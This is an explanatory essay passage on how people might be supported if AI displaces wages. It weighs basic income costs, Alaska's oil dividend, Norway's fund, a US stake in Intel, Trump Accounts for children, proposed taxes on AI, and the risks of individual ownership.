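A basic income would cost so much that governments might be tempted to cut it. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, or about 12% of the GDP of $33.0 trillion recorded for the third quarter of 2026. If AI tripled the size of the economy, the same payments would cost only 4% of GDP, though they would buy less land and energy if those prices rose. Actual schemes are far smaller. Ireland paid 2,000 artists €325 a week in a pilot that began in 2022, and in October 2025 its government announced money for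 a lasting successor, though even a lasting scheme needs funding in each new budget.

A public fund gives people a claim on profits, but they may not control the payouts. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year, ruling that the legislature must approve the dividend like other spending. In 2025 each eligible resident received $1,000.

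Norway's fund also shows how large such a fund would need to be. If the country paid out 3% of the fund's 20 trillion kroner to its 5.6 million people each year, each would get about 107,000 kroner, or a little over $10,000. That would help a great deal but would be hard to live on in Norway, and few countries have saved anywhere near as much per person.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The stake gave the state a direct interest in Intel's profits but gave households no claim to a payment. Governments that came to depend on such stakes might also hesitate to regulate the companies. Even owning every firm may not keep people as customers, since the people in Ely and Szentes's model do and still end up with nothing to consume.

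Money that belongs to individuals is harder for a legislature to withdraw. The US tax law of July 2025 created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts, and the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a real return of 5% a year, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18. If AI pushed the return to 20%, it would grow to about $26,600, which is still not enough to live on for a lifetime. Adults don't receive the grant, and neither will children born after 2028 unless Congress extends it.

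Taxes on AI could raise money every year. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines. The same month, Anthropic listed taxes on AI's output and national funds that own stakes in AI among several policies worth studying, depending on how severe the disruption becomes. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax to discourage layoffs, but a tax meant to support people without wages has a different purpose and raises money only if companies keep using AI. A single country may struggle to collect such a tax if companies can move their computing abroad, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global one.

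Individual ownership seems the hardest of these to cancel by a simple vote, but under the Dawes Act, owners who could sell their land often lost it, and those who couldn't had to rely on officials to manage it. Trump Accounts raise the same problem when the child turns 18. A young adult without a wage may need to sell the shares to pay rent, and will then receive nothing more from them. A permanent ban on selling would prevent this, but people would then have to trust whoever ran the accounts, as Elouise Cobell's family did.
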